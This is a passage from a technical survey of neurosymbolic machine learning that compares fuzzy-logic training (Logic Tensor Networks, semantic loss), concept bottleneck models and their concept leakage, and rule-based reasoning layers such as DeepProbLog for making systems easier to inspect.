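Here (x, y, n) ranges over the training examples, each with two images, x and y, and the sum n of their digits. Ordinary arithmetic checks the condition d₁ + d₂ = n, so when n = 3, only the pairs (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0) enter the mean and receive gradients.

In the earlier example of two images that sum to 1, DeepProbLog gave the sum a probability of 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50. With p = 1, the "there exists" mean gives (0.48 + 0.02)/2 = 0.25, which is the exact probability divided by the number of pairs. This holds because each image shows only one digit, so the pairs don't overlap and the sum needs no correction. The derivatives of the fuzzy value therefore rank the digits in the same order as DeepProbLog's. In this respect, single-digit addition is an easy test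 for fuzzy logic.

In other tasks the rules conflict with each other or with the data. Badreddine and colleagues use an old example with 14 people, some of whom smoke, have cancer or are friends with each other. The knowledge base contains the rules that smokers get cancer and that smoking spreads among friends, but also the facts that two of the people smoke and do not have cancer. In ordinary logic this knowledge base is useless, since anything follows from a contradiction. Training a Logic Tensor Network on it produced a compromise in which the truth values for those two people shifted slightly and the rule about friends held only in part.

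This tolerance is useful with messy data, but it means an inspector can't assume that the trained model follows a written rule. A Logic Tensor Network uses its rules as training targets, so the inspector has to measure how far the trained model follows them. DeepProbLog, by contrast, applies the rules in its program exactly.

### Querying a trained model

That measurement is easy to make, because a truth query can evaluate any formula with the trained networks, on training or new data, whether or not the formula was in the knowledge base. Badreddine and colleagues trained a network on 200 crabs labelled by colour and sex, plus the rules that no crab is both blue and orange or both male and female. During training, they tracked the truth values of three new formulas. The value for "if a crab is blue, it is not orange" rose, while the values for "if a crab is blue, it is orange" and "if a crab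 is blue, it is male" fell. For these queries they raised p from 2 to 5 so that a few exceptions would lower the score more. An engineer could check in the same way whether a driving model ever predicts a green and a red light together, which is an advantage over a network with no named predicates.

A query gives a formula's truth value in one trained model, though, and people may want to know what the rules imply, which can be different. In another of their examples, the whole knowledge base is "A or B", and the truth values of A and B, a and b, both start at 0. The derivative is 1 − b with respect to a and 1 − a with respect to b, so both values rise together, and in all ten runs A and B ended up fully true. Anyone who then queried A would wrongly conclude that it follows from "A or B".

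Badreddine and colleagues suggest looking for a counterexample. A second optimisation makes the truth value of A as low as possible while keeping that of the knowledge base above a threshold, here 0.95. It found A = 0 and B = 1, which shows that A does not follow from the knowledge base. When the search finds no counterexample, they assume that the conclusion holds. This is weaker than a proof because gradient descent can miss a counterexample that exists.

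### Predicting a label

A Logic Tensor Network can produce a label in two ways, and the difference matters for inspection. In the first, a formula defines the label. A driving system could take the truth value of "pedestrian or red light" as its value for "stop", and the rule would then be part of every decision. In the second, the label is a separate neural predicate. The network computes "stop" directly from the image, and the rule "stop if and only if pedestrian or red light" is in the knowledge base as a training target. At run time, the decision depends only on the "stop" output, and the rule is not evaluated. The crab classifier works in this second way, since it labels a crab blue when the output for blue exceeds 0.5, without evaluating any rule about colours.

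For digit addition, Badreddine and colleagues read off the predicted digits and add them. Choosing the sum with the highest truth value would be riskier. Suppose the network gives the first image 0.7 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 0, and the second image 0.7 for a 5 and 0.3 for a 0. Ten digit pairs add to 9, so with p = 1 that sum scores 0.49 / 10 = 0.049. Only one pair adds to 0, so that sum scores 0.09 and wins. With p = 6, the sum 9 scores 0.33 and wins, since the sum 0 still scores 0.09. Badreddine and colleagues concede that p = 1 is adequate for learning this task but that the resulting truth value is not meaningful for reasoning.

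### Reading the numbers

The product operators are one choice among several. Two other classic sets come from the logicians Kurt Gödel and Jan Łukasiewicz. Gödel's "and" takes the smaller of two values and his "or" the larger. Łukasiewicz's "and" is max(a + b − 1, 0) and his "or" is min(a + b, 1). All three sets agree with ordinary logic on 0 and 1 and disagree in between:

| Formula | Product | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Probability |
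|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light (0.9) or pedestrian (0.2) | 0.92 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.92 if independent |
| A and A, where A is 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| A or not A, where A is 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For the driving rule, every set of operators gives "stop", and the product value equals the probability that DeepProbLog computes. Only the Łukasiewicz operators make the condition for stopping completely true, although the network's output for each part is below 1.

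The other two rows are more problematic. "A and A" is equivalent to A, but the product operators give it 0.49 because they multiply the values as if the two occurrences were separate pieces of evidence. "A or not A" is always true, but it gets 0.79. Gödel's operators fix the first problem and Łukasiewicz's fix the second, but neither set fixes both. The product operators also break the distributive laws, under which "A and (B or C)" is equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)".

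Two engineers can therefore write logically equivalent rules and get different degrees of truth. For example, "red light, or a pedestrian without a red light" is equivalent to the driving condition. Under the product operators, its second part has the value 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the whole formula gets 0.9 + 0.02 − 0.018 = 0.902 instead of 0.92. The gap is small here but grows as formulas repeat their parts, and rewriting a rule in an equivalent form could change how a system behaves if it acts above a fixed threshold. Unlike a probability, a degree of truth also can't be checked against frequencies. It can be used to rank two instances of the same formula, but not safely to rank two different formulas.

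A rule's score also depends on how the rule is restricted to relevant cases. In an example from Badreddine and colleagues, a condition holds for the second and third of three objects but not for the first, and the conclusion has the values 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. Averaging the conclusion over the two relevant objects gives 0.75. Writing the rule as "for all objects, if the condition holds then so does the conclusion" gives 0.83, because the first object is scored as 1. If most images contain no red light, a rule about red lights written in this second form can score close to 1 while failing on the few images that do contain one.

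The rules can contradict each other even when the score is perfect. For example, "A or B", "A or not B", "not A or B" and "not A or not B" cannot all be true, because each excludes a different one of the four possible combinations of true and false. Under Łukasiewicz's operators, however, setting A and B to 0.5 gives every rule a value of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Training could therefore reach the best possible objective with truth values that correspond to no state of the world.

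The product operators are safer here, since an "or" reaches 1 only if one of its parts does. But training with them can still produce values that make little sense together. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen describe a system that gives an object 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black" and then trains on the rule that ravens are black. Gradient descent can end with "black" at 1 and "raven" at 0.3. The rule is then fully satisfied, but training raised "black" because the object looked like a raven, and the final values suggest that it probably isn't one.

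### Which operators can learn

The operators also determine what a network learns from a rule, because the gradients depend on them. If a driving image has the label "stop", the product "or" has derivatives of 0.8 for "red light" and 0.1 for "pedestrian", the same as in DeepProbLog. Gödel's "or" has a derivative of 1 for "red light", which has the higher degree of truth, and 0 for "pedestrian". Łukasiewicz's "or" has already reached 1, so both derivatives are 0 and the network gets no correction, even if the road actually has a pedestrian on it and no red light.

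Van Krieken and colleagues analysed a large collection of fuzzy operators for such problems and found many, including well-known ones, unsuitable for training. Gödel's "for all" is the minimum, so only the example with the lowest truth value in a batch receives a gradient, and that example may be an exception to the rule. Łukasiewicz's "for all" is worse because, for n examples, it has a non-zero gradient on only 1/n! of the possible inputs, or about one in 3.6 million for ten examples.

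Implications cause a subtler problem. When a network classifies an object as a raven but not as black, training can better satisfy the rule "ravens are black" by raising the value of "black" or lowering the value of "raven". Under the product operators, the gradient that raises "black" is proportional to the value of "raven", and the gradient that lowers "raven" is proportional to one minus the value of "black". Most things are neither ravens nor black, so the second gradient dominates, and the network learns mainly what is not a raven.

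In their experiments, a network learned to recognise MNIST digits from labels for only 1 per cent of the images, plus rules about a predicate "same", such as "if x is a zero and y is a zero, they are the same digit". Without any rules, the network reached 95.2 per cent accuracy. With rules, it reached 96.5 per cent using the product operators, 95.3 using Gödel's and 94.9 using Łukasiewicz's. In the product run, only 8 per cent of the total gradient went to the conclusions of rules, and 72 per cent of that pushed in the right direction, compared with 99 per cent of the gradient that went to the conditions.

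Van Krieken and colleagues achieved higher accuracy when they gave up a consistent logic and mixed operators from different families. Their best run, with two sets of rules and a mixture of operators, reached 98.0 per cent. But mixed operators no longer obey the usual logical laws, so the degrees of truth become harder to interpret as the network becomes more accurate. Mixing is also fragile, because how well an operator works depends on the others used with it. In one series on a predicate for "these digits sum to 9", they changed only the operators for "and" and "or". Łukasiewicz's pair reached 97.0 per cent and the product pair only 20.3, although a consistent set of product operators had reached 96.1 on the same problem.

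These are small experiments on an easy dataset, and van Krieken and colleagues note that the ladder network, a method without any logic, had reached 98.9 per cent with 100 labelled images. The experiments help compare the operators but provide little evidence on whether fuzzy rules are the best use of unlabelled data. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) repeats the main findings and still calls for a proper empirical comparison of the ways to bring background knowledge into training.

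### The case for fuzzy logic

Badreddine and colleagues adopted much of this analysis. Their recommended configuration uses the product connectives with generalised means, and shifts the inputs slightly away from 0 and 1, where the gradients would vanish or explode. They also argue that their approach is faster, because evaluating a formula takes one forward pass and no compilation, and more expressive, because the language includes full first-order logic with function symbols. They describe DeepProbLog as limited to a language without functions and required to treat anything it cannot derive as false.

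On digit addition, they compared their system with a convolutional network that predicts the sum directly, and with the published DeepProbLog figures:

| Task | Training examples | Neural baseline | Logic Tensor Networks | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit numbers | 30,000 | 95.95% | 98.04% | 97.20% |
| One-digit numbers | 3,000 | 70.59% | 93.49% | 92.18% |
| Two-digit numbers | 15,000 | 47.19% | 95.37% | 95.16% |
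| Two-digit numbers | 1,500 | 2.07% | 88.21% | 87.21% |

The table supports the claim that fuzzy logic can train a digit classifier from sums about as well as exact probability can, but the results aren't comparable enough to rank the two systems. About one run in five got stuck early in training, and Badreddine and colleagues averaged the best 10 of 15 runs for both their own system and the baseline. They took the DeepProbLog figures from the DeepProbLog paper. The two papers' baselines differ by almost 14 points on two-digit numbers with 15,000 examples, far more than the gap between the logical systems.

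The exponent p in "there exists", which has no equivalent in DeepProbLog, also had to be tuned. Setting p = 2 from the start gave poor results on two-digit numbers, because a strict "there exists" favours whichever pair of digits happens to score highest before the network has learned anything. Raising p gradually from 1 to 6 worked best.

Logic Tensor Networks took 3.4 milliseconds to process 32 test examples with one-digit numbers and 5.7 milliseconds with two-digit numbers, while the baseline took 1.5 and 2.1. Badreddine and colleagues did not time DeepProbLog on the same machine. Fuzzy logic avoids only the computation needed for counting. The addition formula still has to cover every combination of digits that gives the right sum, so the computation has the same tenfold growth as in DeepProbLog.

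The defence is therefore fairly convincing for training but has little bearing on reading the formulas. None of these measures ensures that equivalent formulas have the same truth value, and the extra expressive power gives people more ways to write the same rule.

### The semantic loss: rules in training only

It is possible to keep probabilities, so that equivalent formulas always get the same value, and still use the rules only as a target for training. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) does this with a penalty for outputs that are unlikely to satisfy a rule. If α is the rule and pᵢ is the network's probability for statement i, the semantic loss is, up to a constant factor,

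L(α, p) = −log Σ ∏ pᵢ (over the statements true in x) × ∏ (1 − pᵢ) (over the statements false in x)

where the sum runs over every assignment x of true and false that satisfies α. The sum is a weighted model count, as in DeepProbLog, and the loss is zero when the outputs satisfy the rule with certainty. During training it joins the ordinary loss for labelled examples.

The rule needs no labels, so the network can also learn from unlabelled data. In the paper's main experiments, the rule is that exactly one class applies to each image. If a network gives three classes a probability of one third each, the chance that exactly one applies is 0.44 and the loss is 0.81. Outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give a chance of 0.58 and a loss of 0.54. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the network towards a confident prediction on unlabelled images, usually for the class that already has the highest output.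 With this loss added, standard networks came close to or matched the best results of the time for learning from few labels on the image collections MNIST, FASHION and CIFAR-10.

Suppose a driving network outputs 0.9 for "red light", 0.2 for "pedestrian" and 0.3 for "stop". The rule holds if the car stops and there is a red light or a pedestrian, with probability 0.92 × 0.3 = 0.276, or if it drives on and there is neither, with probability 0.08 × 0.7 = 0.056. The total is 0.332 and the loss is 1.10. Training raises "stop" strongly and lowers "red light" somewhat, because either change makes the outputs more consistent with the rule.

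After training, the engineers can delete the rule and the network will behave exactly as before, because it computes "stop", "red light" and "pedestrian" from the image using the same weights. If it again returns 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3, no component corrects the contradiction. Someone who says the car stopped because of a red light is describing a pattern that training encouraged, with no evidence that the network computed its answer that way. Raising "pedestrian" from 0.2 to 1 by hand also leaves "stop" at 0.3, because the network doesn't compute one output from the other. Engineers can still count how often the outputs break the rule on test images, but a low count describes only the network's behaviour on those images.

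## Concept bottleneck models: a learned top layer in place of given rules

Digit addition and the driving rule are convenient examples because anyone can write the rules down, but few people could write rules that identify 200 bird species from their markings. Concept bottleneck models suit such cases because they learn the top layer from examples in which people have labelled the concepts.

Koh and colleagues argue that the design helps experts check a model. For example, a person can often name a bird's wing colour without knowing its species, so they can tell whether a model that uses wing colour to identify species has the colour right.

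### The 2020 model

Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary image classifier into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one of its layers to one unit per concept and adding a loss that ties each unit to its concept's label. The layers up to that point form the concept extractor g, and the rest form the top layer f, so the image can affect the label only through the concepts. They compare three ways of training the two parts:

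- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and f to the true concepts, and joins them only at the end.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to the concept values that g predicts.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss.

The weight λ sets how much errors in the concepts count. As λ approaches 0, the model turns into an ordinary classifier.

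The main results are six years old and come from networks that were standard at the time. One task was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts and a small three-layer network as the top layer. The jointly trained model had a root mean square error of 0.418, slightly better than the standard network's 0.441. It helped that radiologists use the same ten signs to assign the grade. The other task was to identify birds from 112 yes-or-no attributes, using a linear top layer, which scores each species by a weighted sum of the attributes. The jointly trained model misidentified 19.9 per cent of the birds, the other two versions about 24 per cent, and the standard network 17.5 per cent.

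Concepts helped more when the test images differed from the training images. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto one type of background in training, then changed which background went with which species for the test. The standard network misclassified 63 per cent of the test birds, and the jointly trained bottleneck model misclassified 48 per cent.

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true ones. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But a jointly trained x-ray model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when it received the true concepts. Linear layers are easy to read, but corrections worked less well with a linear top layer than with the three-layer network. Koh and colleagues had no explanation for this difference.

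Later models reduce the labelling work. Marra and colleagues describe "label-free" versions, in which pretrained language and vision models propose the concepts and link them to the network's internal values. They warn that such a model may inherit the pretrained models' errors about the concepts. *LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) reports that a label-free model identified 74.3 per cent of birds correctly, compared with 75.2 per cent for a standard concept bottleneck model.

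### The top layers compared

| | Concept bottleneck model | DeepProbLog | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rules come from | Training data | A person | A person |
| Labels needed | Concepts and final answers | Final answers | Final answers |
| Whether the label obeys the rules | As far as the data taught them | Always, given the concept probabilities | Only approximately, unless a formula computes the label |
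| What the layer works on | A fixed list of concepts | Any number of objects and their relations | Any number of objects and their relations |
| Explanation of an answer | A weight for each concept, if the layer is linear | A proof from facts and rules | Degrees of truth of formulas |

A linear layer can express the driving rule exactly, for example by stopping whenever 2 × red light + 2 × pedestrian − 1 is above zero. But if almost every "stop" in the training data involves a red light, training might instead settle on 3 × red light + 0.5 × pedestrian − 1. A pedestrian alone then scores −0.5, and the car drives on. An engineer can spot this mistake by reading the two weights. The bird model has 112 weights for each of 200 species, or 22,400 in all, so nobody is likely to find a comparable mistake by reading them.

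Because its list of concepts is fixed, a bottleneck model has to be changed when the number of objects changes. A model for adding two digits needs twenty concepts, such as "the first image is a 3" and "the second image is a 5". A third image adds ten more, and the top layer has to learn addition again. In DeepProbLog, the same "digit" predicate applies to every image, and the program does the addition. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) compares bottleneck concepts to a "propositional version of neural predicates", meaning statements without variables.

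In return, a bottleneck model works where nobody knows the rules, and the concept labels directly train its concepts to match their names. DeepProbLog's coin experiment showed that, without such labels, learned concepts can fail to match their names.

### What a linear layer cannot compute

In that experiment, the label gave only whether two coins showed the same side. Take a = 1 if the first coin shows heads and b = 1 if the second does, and 0 otherwise. One rule defines when the coins differ:

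different ⇔ (a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (¬a ∧ b)

where ¬ means "not". This is the parity of two binary concepts: it is true when an odd number of them hold. A linear layer would need weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant t such that w₁a + w₂b + t is positive when the coins differ and negative when they match. That gives four conditions:

- both tails: t < 0
- only the first coin heads: w₁ + t > 0
- only the second coin heads: w₂ + t > 0
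- both heads: w₁ + w₂ + t < 0

Adding the two conditions for different coins gives w₁ + w₂ + 2t > 0, and adding the two for matching coins gives w₁ + w₂ + 2t < 0. These inequalities contradict each other, so no such weights exist.

Digit addition contains the same pattern. The pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) add up to 1, but (0, 0) and (1, 1) don't, so a linear layer can't compute whether the sum is 1. The linear top layer scored 0.00 per cent when Debot and colleagues treated each possible sum as a separate yes-or-no question and counted an example as correct only if every answer was right.

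That score understates how well linear layers can add. A linear layer can add perfectly if it instead scores each of the 19 possible sums and picks the one with the highest score. For digits i and j, giving each sum s a score of 2s(i + j) − s² always ranks the correct sum highest. Scoring each class separately doesn't help with parity, which has only two classes, so a linear layer still can't compute it.

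A more flexible top layer solves the problem but has drawbacks. In the same test, a small neural network scored 97.41 per cent and a decision tree 96.73 per cent. The network's weights no longer show how much each concept matters. The decision tree is readable, but gradients can't pass through it, so it can't be trained together with the concept extractor.

### Concept leakage

Bottleneck models usually pass on soft concepts, which are probabilities or raw scores, because these give more accurate labels than hard concepts, which are only 0 or 1. Soft values can also carry information that has nothing to do with the concept's name, which is known as concept leakage. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which can't distinguish cats from dogs. But the extractor might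 output 0.96 for fur and 0.94 for tail on every cat, and the reverse on every dog. A top layer that compares the two numbers can then identify the animal.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as the information about the label y that the soft concepts ĉ add to the hard concepts c:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here H is the remaining uncertainty about the label, in bits. If all the animals have fur and a tail and half of them are cats, the hard concepts leave one bit of uncertainty. The soft values remove it completely, so the leakage is one bit.

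Leakage can occur even when the extractor is trained without the final labels, so that training does not push it to encode them. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of MNIST digits, then trained an extractor on just two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", for which the correct answer was always no. With the extractor fixed, they trained a top layer to predict from its two outputs whether the digit was odd or even. The concepts contain no information about this, so accuracy should have been 50 per cent, but it was 69 per cent. The outputs still varied with the shape of the digit, and the top layer learned to use that variation.

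In their second experiment, the label depended on three independent yes-or-no concepts and was positive when at least two of them held. The model had only two of the three. The true values of those two concepts allow an area under the ROC curve of at most 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two concept values must also have carried information about the missing third. Its high score is therefore not evidence that two concepts determine the label.

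Havasi and colleagues measured what leakage does to the bird model. Their concept score counts an image only if all 112 concepts are correct:

| Model | All concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

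With λ = 0.01, the model almost never gets all of an image's concepts right but still identifies four out of five birds. Koh and colleagues used the same λ for their joint bird model and reported an average concept error of only 3.1 per cent. The two results are compatible, since 3.1 per cent of 112 concepts is three or four wrong concepts per image. A model can therefore average 97 per cent concept accuracy and still almost never get every concept in an image right.

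Leakage also makes correcting a model's concepts less effective. When Havasi and colleagues gave the jointly trained soft models the true value of every concept, the models still misidentified birds, because replacing the soft values also removed the information hidden in them. Hard models improved with each correction.

Their remedy keeps the concepts hard and restores the lost accuracy in two ways. The extractor predicts the concepts in sequence, so that each prediction can use the earlier ones ("scales" is unlikely after "fur"). If the concepts don't contain enough information for the task, a side channel of extra, unnamed concepts carries the rest, and users can switch it off when they need an explanation in named concepts alone. Koh and colleagues had worried that a side channel would weaken corrections, but Havasi and colleagues found that corrections remained about as effective as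 in a model with the full set of concepts.

Researchers disagree about whether hard concepts eliminate leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used datasets whose concepts were uninformative by design and found that accuracy dropped to about 50 per cent, as it should, with hard concepts. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts, each splitting the images at random, can carry a good deal of information about the data. An accurate label is therefore poor evidence that the concepts are meaningful, even though this isn't leakage by the definition above, since the information is in the hard values themselves.

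### What a fixed reasoning layer prevents

In the cat and dog example, leakage depends on a top layer that learns what a difference of 0.02 between two concepts means, which a written rule can't do. If a DeepProbLog program multiplies the probabilities of "fur" and "tail", 0.96 × 0.94 gives the same result whichever concept has the higher value, so the program can't use the difference to tell cats from dogs. Fixing the rules therefore stops the top layer from adapting to quirks of the extractor.

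The extractor can still adapt to the rules. Suppose the driving data include cars that stopped at stop signs, which the rule doesn't mention. Training can fit these labels only by raising the probability of "red light" or "pedestrian". If the extractor learns to output 0.4 for both at a stop sign, DeepProbLog computes the probability of "stop" as 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, and the car stops. An engineer who treats values below 0.5 as "absent" will read the log as a decision to stop with no red light and no pedestrian. The engineer also can't tell from the log whether the extractor learned these values to fit the stop-sign labels or was uncertain about two blurred shapes, in which case the calculation is sound.

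Rounding the concepts to 0 or 1 before applying the rule would make the decision agree with the log, but the extractor could still learn to output 1 for "red light" at every stop sign. The concept would then have the wrong meaning, and no restriction on the top layer can fix that.

### The Deep Concept Reasoner: a new rule for every input

Several models are designed to produce readable rules without a person writing them. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) starts from models that represent each concept both as a degree of truth and as an embedding, a list of numbers that carries more information. Embeddings improve accuracy, but people can't interpret their individual numbers.

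The Deep Concept Reasoner uses the embeddings only to build a rule, then evaluates it on the concepts' degrees of truth. For each class, one small network determines whether a concept is relevant, and another determines whether it is negated. The rule joins the relevant concepts with "and". For the class "banana" and the concepts "soft", "round" and "yellow", the networks might mark "soft" as irrelevant and negate "round", which gives the rule "not round and yellow". If "round" has the value 0.1 and "yellow" 0.8, then "not round" has the value 0.9. Gödel's "and" takes the smaller of 0.9 and 0.8, so the image is a banana to degree 0.8.

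On digit addition, the Deep Concept Reasoner reached 97.4 per cent accuracy without being given the rules or any digit labels, about the same as DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, which were given the rules. The rules it learned were also correct, for instance that the sum is 17 if the digits are 9 and 8 or 8 and 9. However, learning rules and concepts together without concept labels can lead to a joint reasoning shortcut, where the rules, the concepts or both are wrong.

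The rule for one image may differ from the rule for the next, so there is no single set of rules to inspect. Barbiero and colleagues collect the rules from the training images and join them with "or", but they acknowledge that this only approximates the model's overall behaviour. The embeddings also let information bypass the degrees of truth. The model's largest advantage over other interpretable models, up to 25 percentage points, came on tasks where the degrees of truth lack the necessary information, so that information must have entered through the choice of rule. A person can check that "not round and yellow" holds for an image, but cannot tell why the networks chose that rule.

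### The Concept-based Memory Reasoner: a learned rulebook

Debot and colleagues, who include several of the Deep Concept Reasoner's designers, limit the choice to a fixed list of learned rules. In their Concept-based Memory Reasoner, each rule gives every concept one of three roles: it must be true, it must be false, or it is irrelevant. A neural network called the selector looks at the input and assigns a probability to each rule, and the system evaluates the rules on the concepts. The probability of a positive answer is

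P(y = 1) = Σ P(rule s is selected) × P(rule s holds)

summed over the rulebook. Training uses concept labels and also favours rules that resemble the typical concepts of the examples they apply to, so that a rule describes a recognisable case.

The model learned all the correct rules for digit addition in every run and reached 97.25 per cent accuracy. When Debot and colleagues deliberately made the rulebook too small, the model learned wrong rules. They added correct rules by hand halfway through training, and the model used them and also corrected the wrong rules it had learned. In the same tests, the Deep Concept Reasoner scored 90.70 per cent on addition and no better than chance on birds.

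Because the rulebook is fixed after training, a program can check whether a property holds for every combination of concepts and every choice of rule. On photographs of faces, Debot and colleagues verified that the model never labels someone it considers bald as having wavy hair. But the selector limits what these checks can prove. Suppose the rulebook contains "stop if there is a red light" and "stop if there is a pedestrian". The program can prove that the car never stops without one of the two, which the written driving rule also guarantees. It can't prove that the car always stops for a pedestrian, as the written rule requires, because the selector might choose the red-light rule for an image that shows only a pedestrian.

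Debot and colleagues also prove that the selector can make the concepts irrelevant with only three rules: one that always holds, one that requires every concept to be true, and one that requires every concept to be false. The selector answers yes by picking the rule that always holds, and no by picking whichever of the other two fails for the current concepts. They present this as a strength because it lets the model match any ordinary classifier, and they rely on the preference for typical rules to keep the rulebook meaningful.

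Their results show that the selector supplies information the concepts lack. In one version of digit addition, they removed the concepts for 0 and 1, so the remaining concepts don't distinguish these digits. If all digits are equally common, the best possible accuracy from hard concepts alone is about 82 per cent. The decision tree reached 77.63 per cent and the Memory Reasoner 94.65. The accuracy above 82 per cent has to come from the selector, which works directly from the images and is as opaque as any neural network.

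### LogicCBMs: logic gates before a linear layer

Vemuri and colleagues' LogicCBM keeps the linear layer but feeds it logical combinations of concepts. It pairs up concepts and passes each pair to a unit that learns which of 16 logical operations to apply, such as "and", "or", "implies" or "exactly one of". Fuzzy formulas make the operations trainable. For example, "exactly one of a and b" becomes a + b − 2ab, which gives the parity that a linear layer can't compute on its own. The linear layer then adds up the results with separate weights for each class.

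| Dataset | Standard bottleneck | Neural network as top layer | LogicCBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 75.20% | 72.63% | 81.13% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 88.81% | 89.15% | 90.04% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 55.39% | 65.00% | 68.46% |

On a larger collection of scenes with more than 500 categories, the standard model and the LogicCBM both reached about 85 per cent. Comparisons with other papers are unreliable. For a bottleneck model with hard concepts on birds, Vemuri and colleagues report 63.57 per cent, while Havasi and colleagues report 79.5 per cent.

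On artificial data with known rules, LogicCBMs recovered those rules exactly. They also stated them more concisely than the Deep Concept Reasoner, which has to express "exactly one of" using "and", "or" and "not". On real images, the learned formulas are less clearly rules in any useful sense. One associates the grasshopper sparrow with either a grey primary colour or an olive belly, but not both. Pairing concepts at random worked as well as learning which to pair, which suggests that the linear layer benefits from many combinations, whether or not each is meaningful. The final answer is still a weighted sum, so the explanation is a list of weights on small formulas, with no proof that the label follows from them.

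## The case that a reasoning layer makes a system easier to inspect

A DeepProbLog program provides a derivation of each answer, which lists the facts and rules that the answer follows from. The main argument for reasoning layers is that people can read a derivation, change a fact or a rule in it, and calculate what the system would have done instead.

### The argument and its conditions

Marra and colleagues set two conditions for calling these models interpretable by design: bounded reasoning and shared meanings. If both hold, a user can trace a prediction back to the symbols that produced it and correct any that are wrong. The corrections can also serve as training data, so the model is less likely to repeat the same mistakes on similar inputs.

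An explicit reasoning layer also preserves the meaning of the numbers. Suppose a network gives two independent events probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2. The probability of both is then 0.14, which a probabilistic reasoning layer returns by construction. An ordinary network layer given the same values could return 0.5. Marra and colleagues point out that forcing the output to lie between 0 and 1 doesn't make it the right probability.

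Third, they argue that a reasoning layer can guarantee that a system follows a rule. A penalty during training only encourages this, because training weighs the rule against other goals. A layer that runs with the system can check each proposed action and reject any that breaks the rule. The guarantee still depends on perception, since a layer that forbids driving through red lights stops the car only at the red lights that the network detects.

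Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, which came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. RAIL stands for reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning. Under "interfacing", they ask that users be able to guide the system and receive explanations from it. A logic program can serve both purposes, since an expert can write a rule in it and later read the same rule in a trace. A neural network's internal values are poorly suited to either. However, people often have to specify the symbols fully by hand, and Chiatti and colleagues accept that this can make learning harder.

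They also acknowledge that the two channels can differ greatly in quality. Their example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, which writes its proofs in a language that a computer can check. A user can give it new lemmas, and the checker guarantees that a finished proof is correct, but the user can't get an explanation from AlphaProof of why it proposed a particular lemma. The driving system has the same gap between its rule and its network.

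*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* makes the most ambitious version of the argument, that people should be able to inspect a model's reasoning while it runs. Tools that analyse an ordinary network usually reconstruct its reasoning after it has produced an output. The paper instead proposes models with checkpoints, which are intermediate values that people can read without extra tools and that the rest of the computation depends on. In its example, a customer-service system calculates a refund as a named value that someone can audit and change before any money moves.

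The paper focuses on large language models and reports no experiments. It argues that the single checkpoint of a concept bottleneck model is too weak for them, because inspecting one point in a long computation doesn't reveal which step caused a bad output. It also acknowledges that most existing neuro-symbolic models have a small network and work in one narrow domain. Nobody has a set of symbols as broad as what a language model can discuss, and Cyc, a project that began building one in the 1980s, never reached that breadth. The argument is easier to assess on a small system with one rule.

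### One driving decision

With "red light" at 0.9 and "pedestrian" at 0.2, the driving rule gives "stop" a probability of 0.92. Four possible worlds lie behind that number:

| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Decision | Share of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.72 | Stop | 78% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.18 | Stop | 20% |
| No | Yes | 0.02 | Stop | 2% |
| No | No | 0.08 | Drive on | – |

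*Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (De Raedt and Kimmig, 2013) defines two standard ways to turn this into an explanation. The most probable explanation is the most likely complete world in which the conclusion holds, which here is the first row, a red light and no pedestrian. The Viterbi proof is the most likely set of facts sufficient to prove the conclusion, which here is "red light" alone, with probability 0.9. *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (2010) uses "explanation" in this second sense, for a minimal set of probabilistic facts from which the query follows.

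For an engineer who wants to know why the car stopped, the proof is more useful than the most probable explanation. The most probable explanation includes "no pedestrian", which is not a reason to stop. If the program also had a fact for green lights, the most probable explanation would have to include a value for that too, although the rule ignores green lights. *Inference and learning in probabilistic logic programs using weighted Boolean formulas* (2013) assigns facts that have no bearing on the query whichever truth value is more likely. Because the most probable explanation gives every fact a value, it is more useful for comparing the system's whole reading of a scene with the picture.

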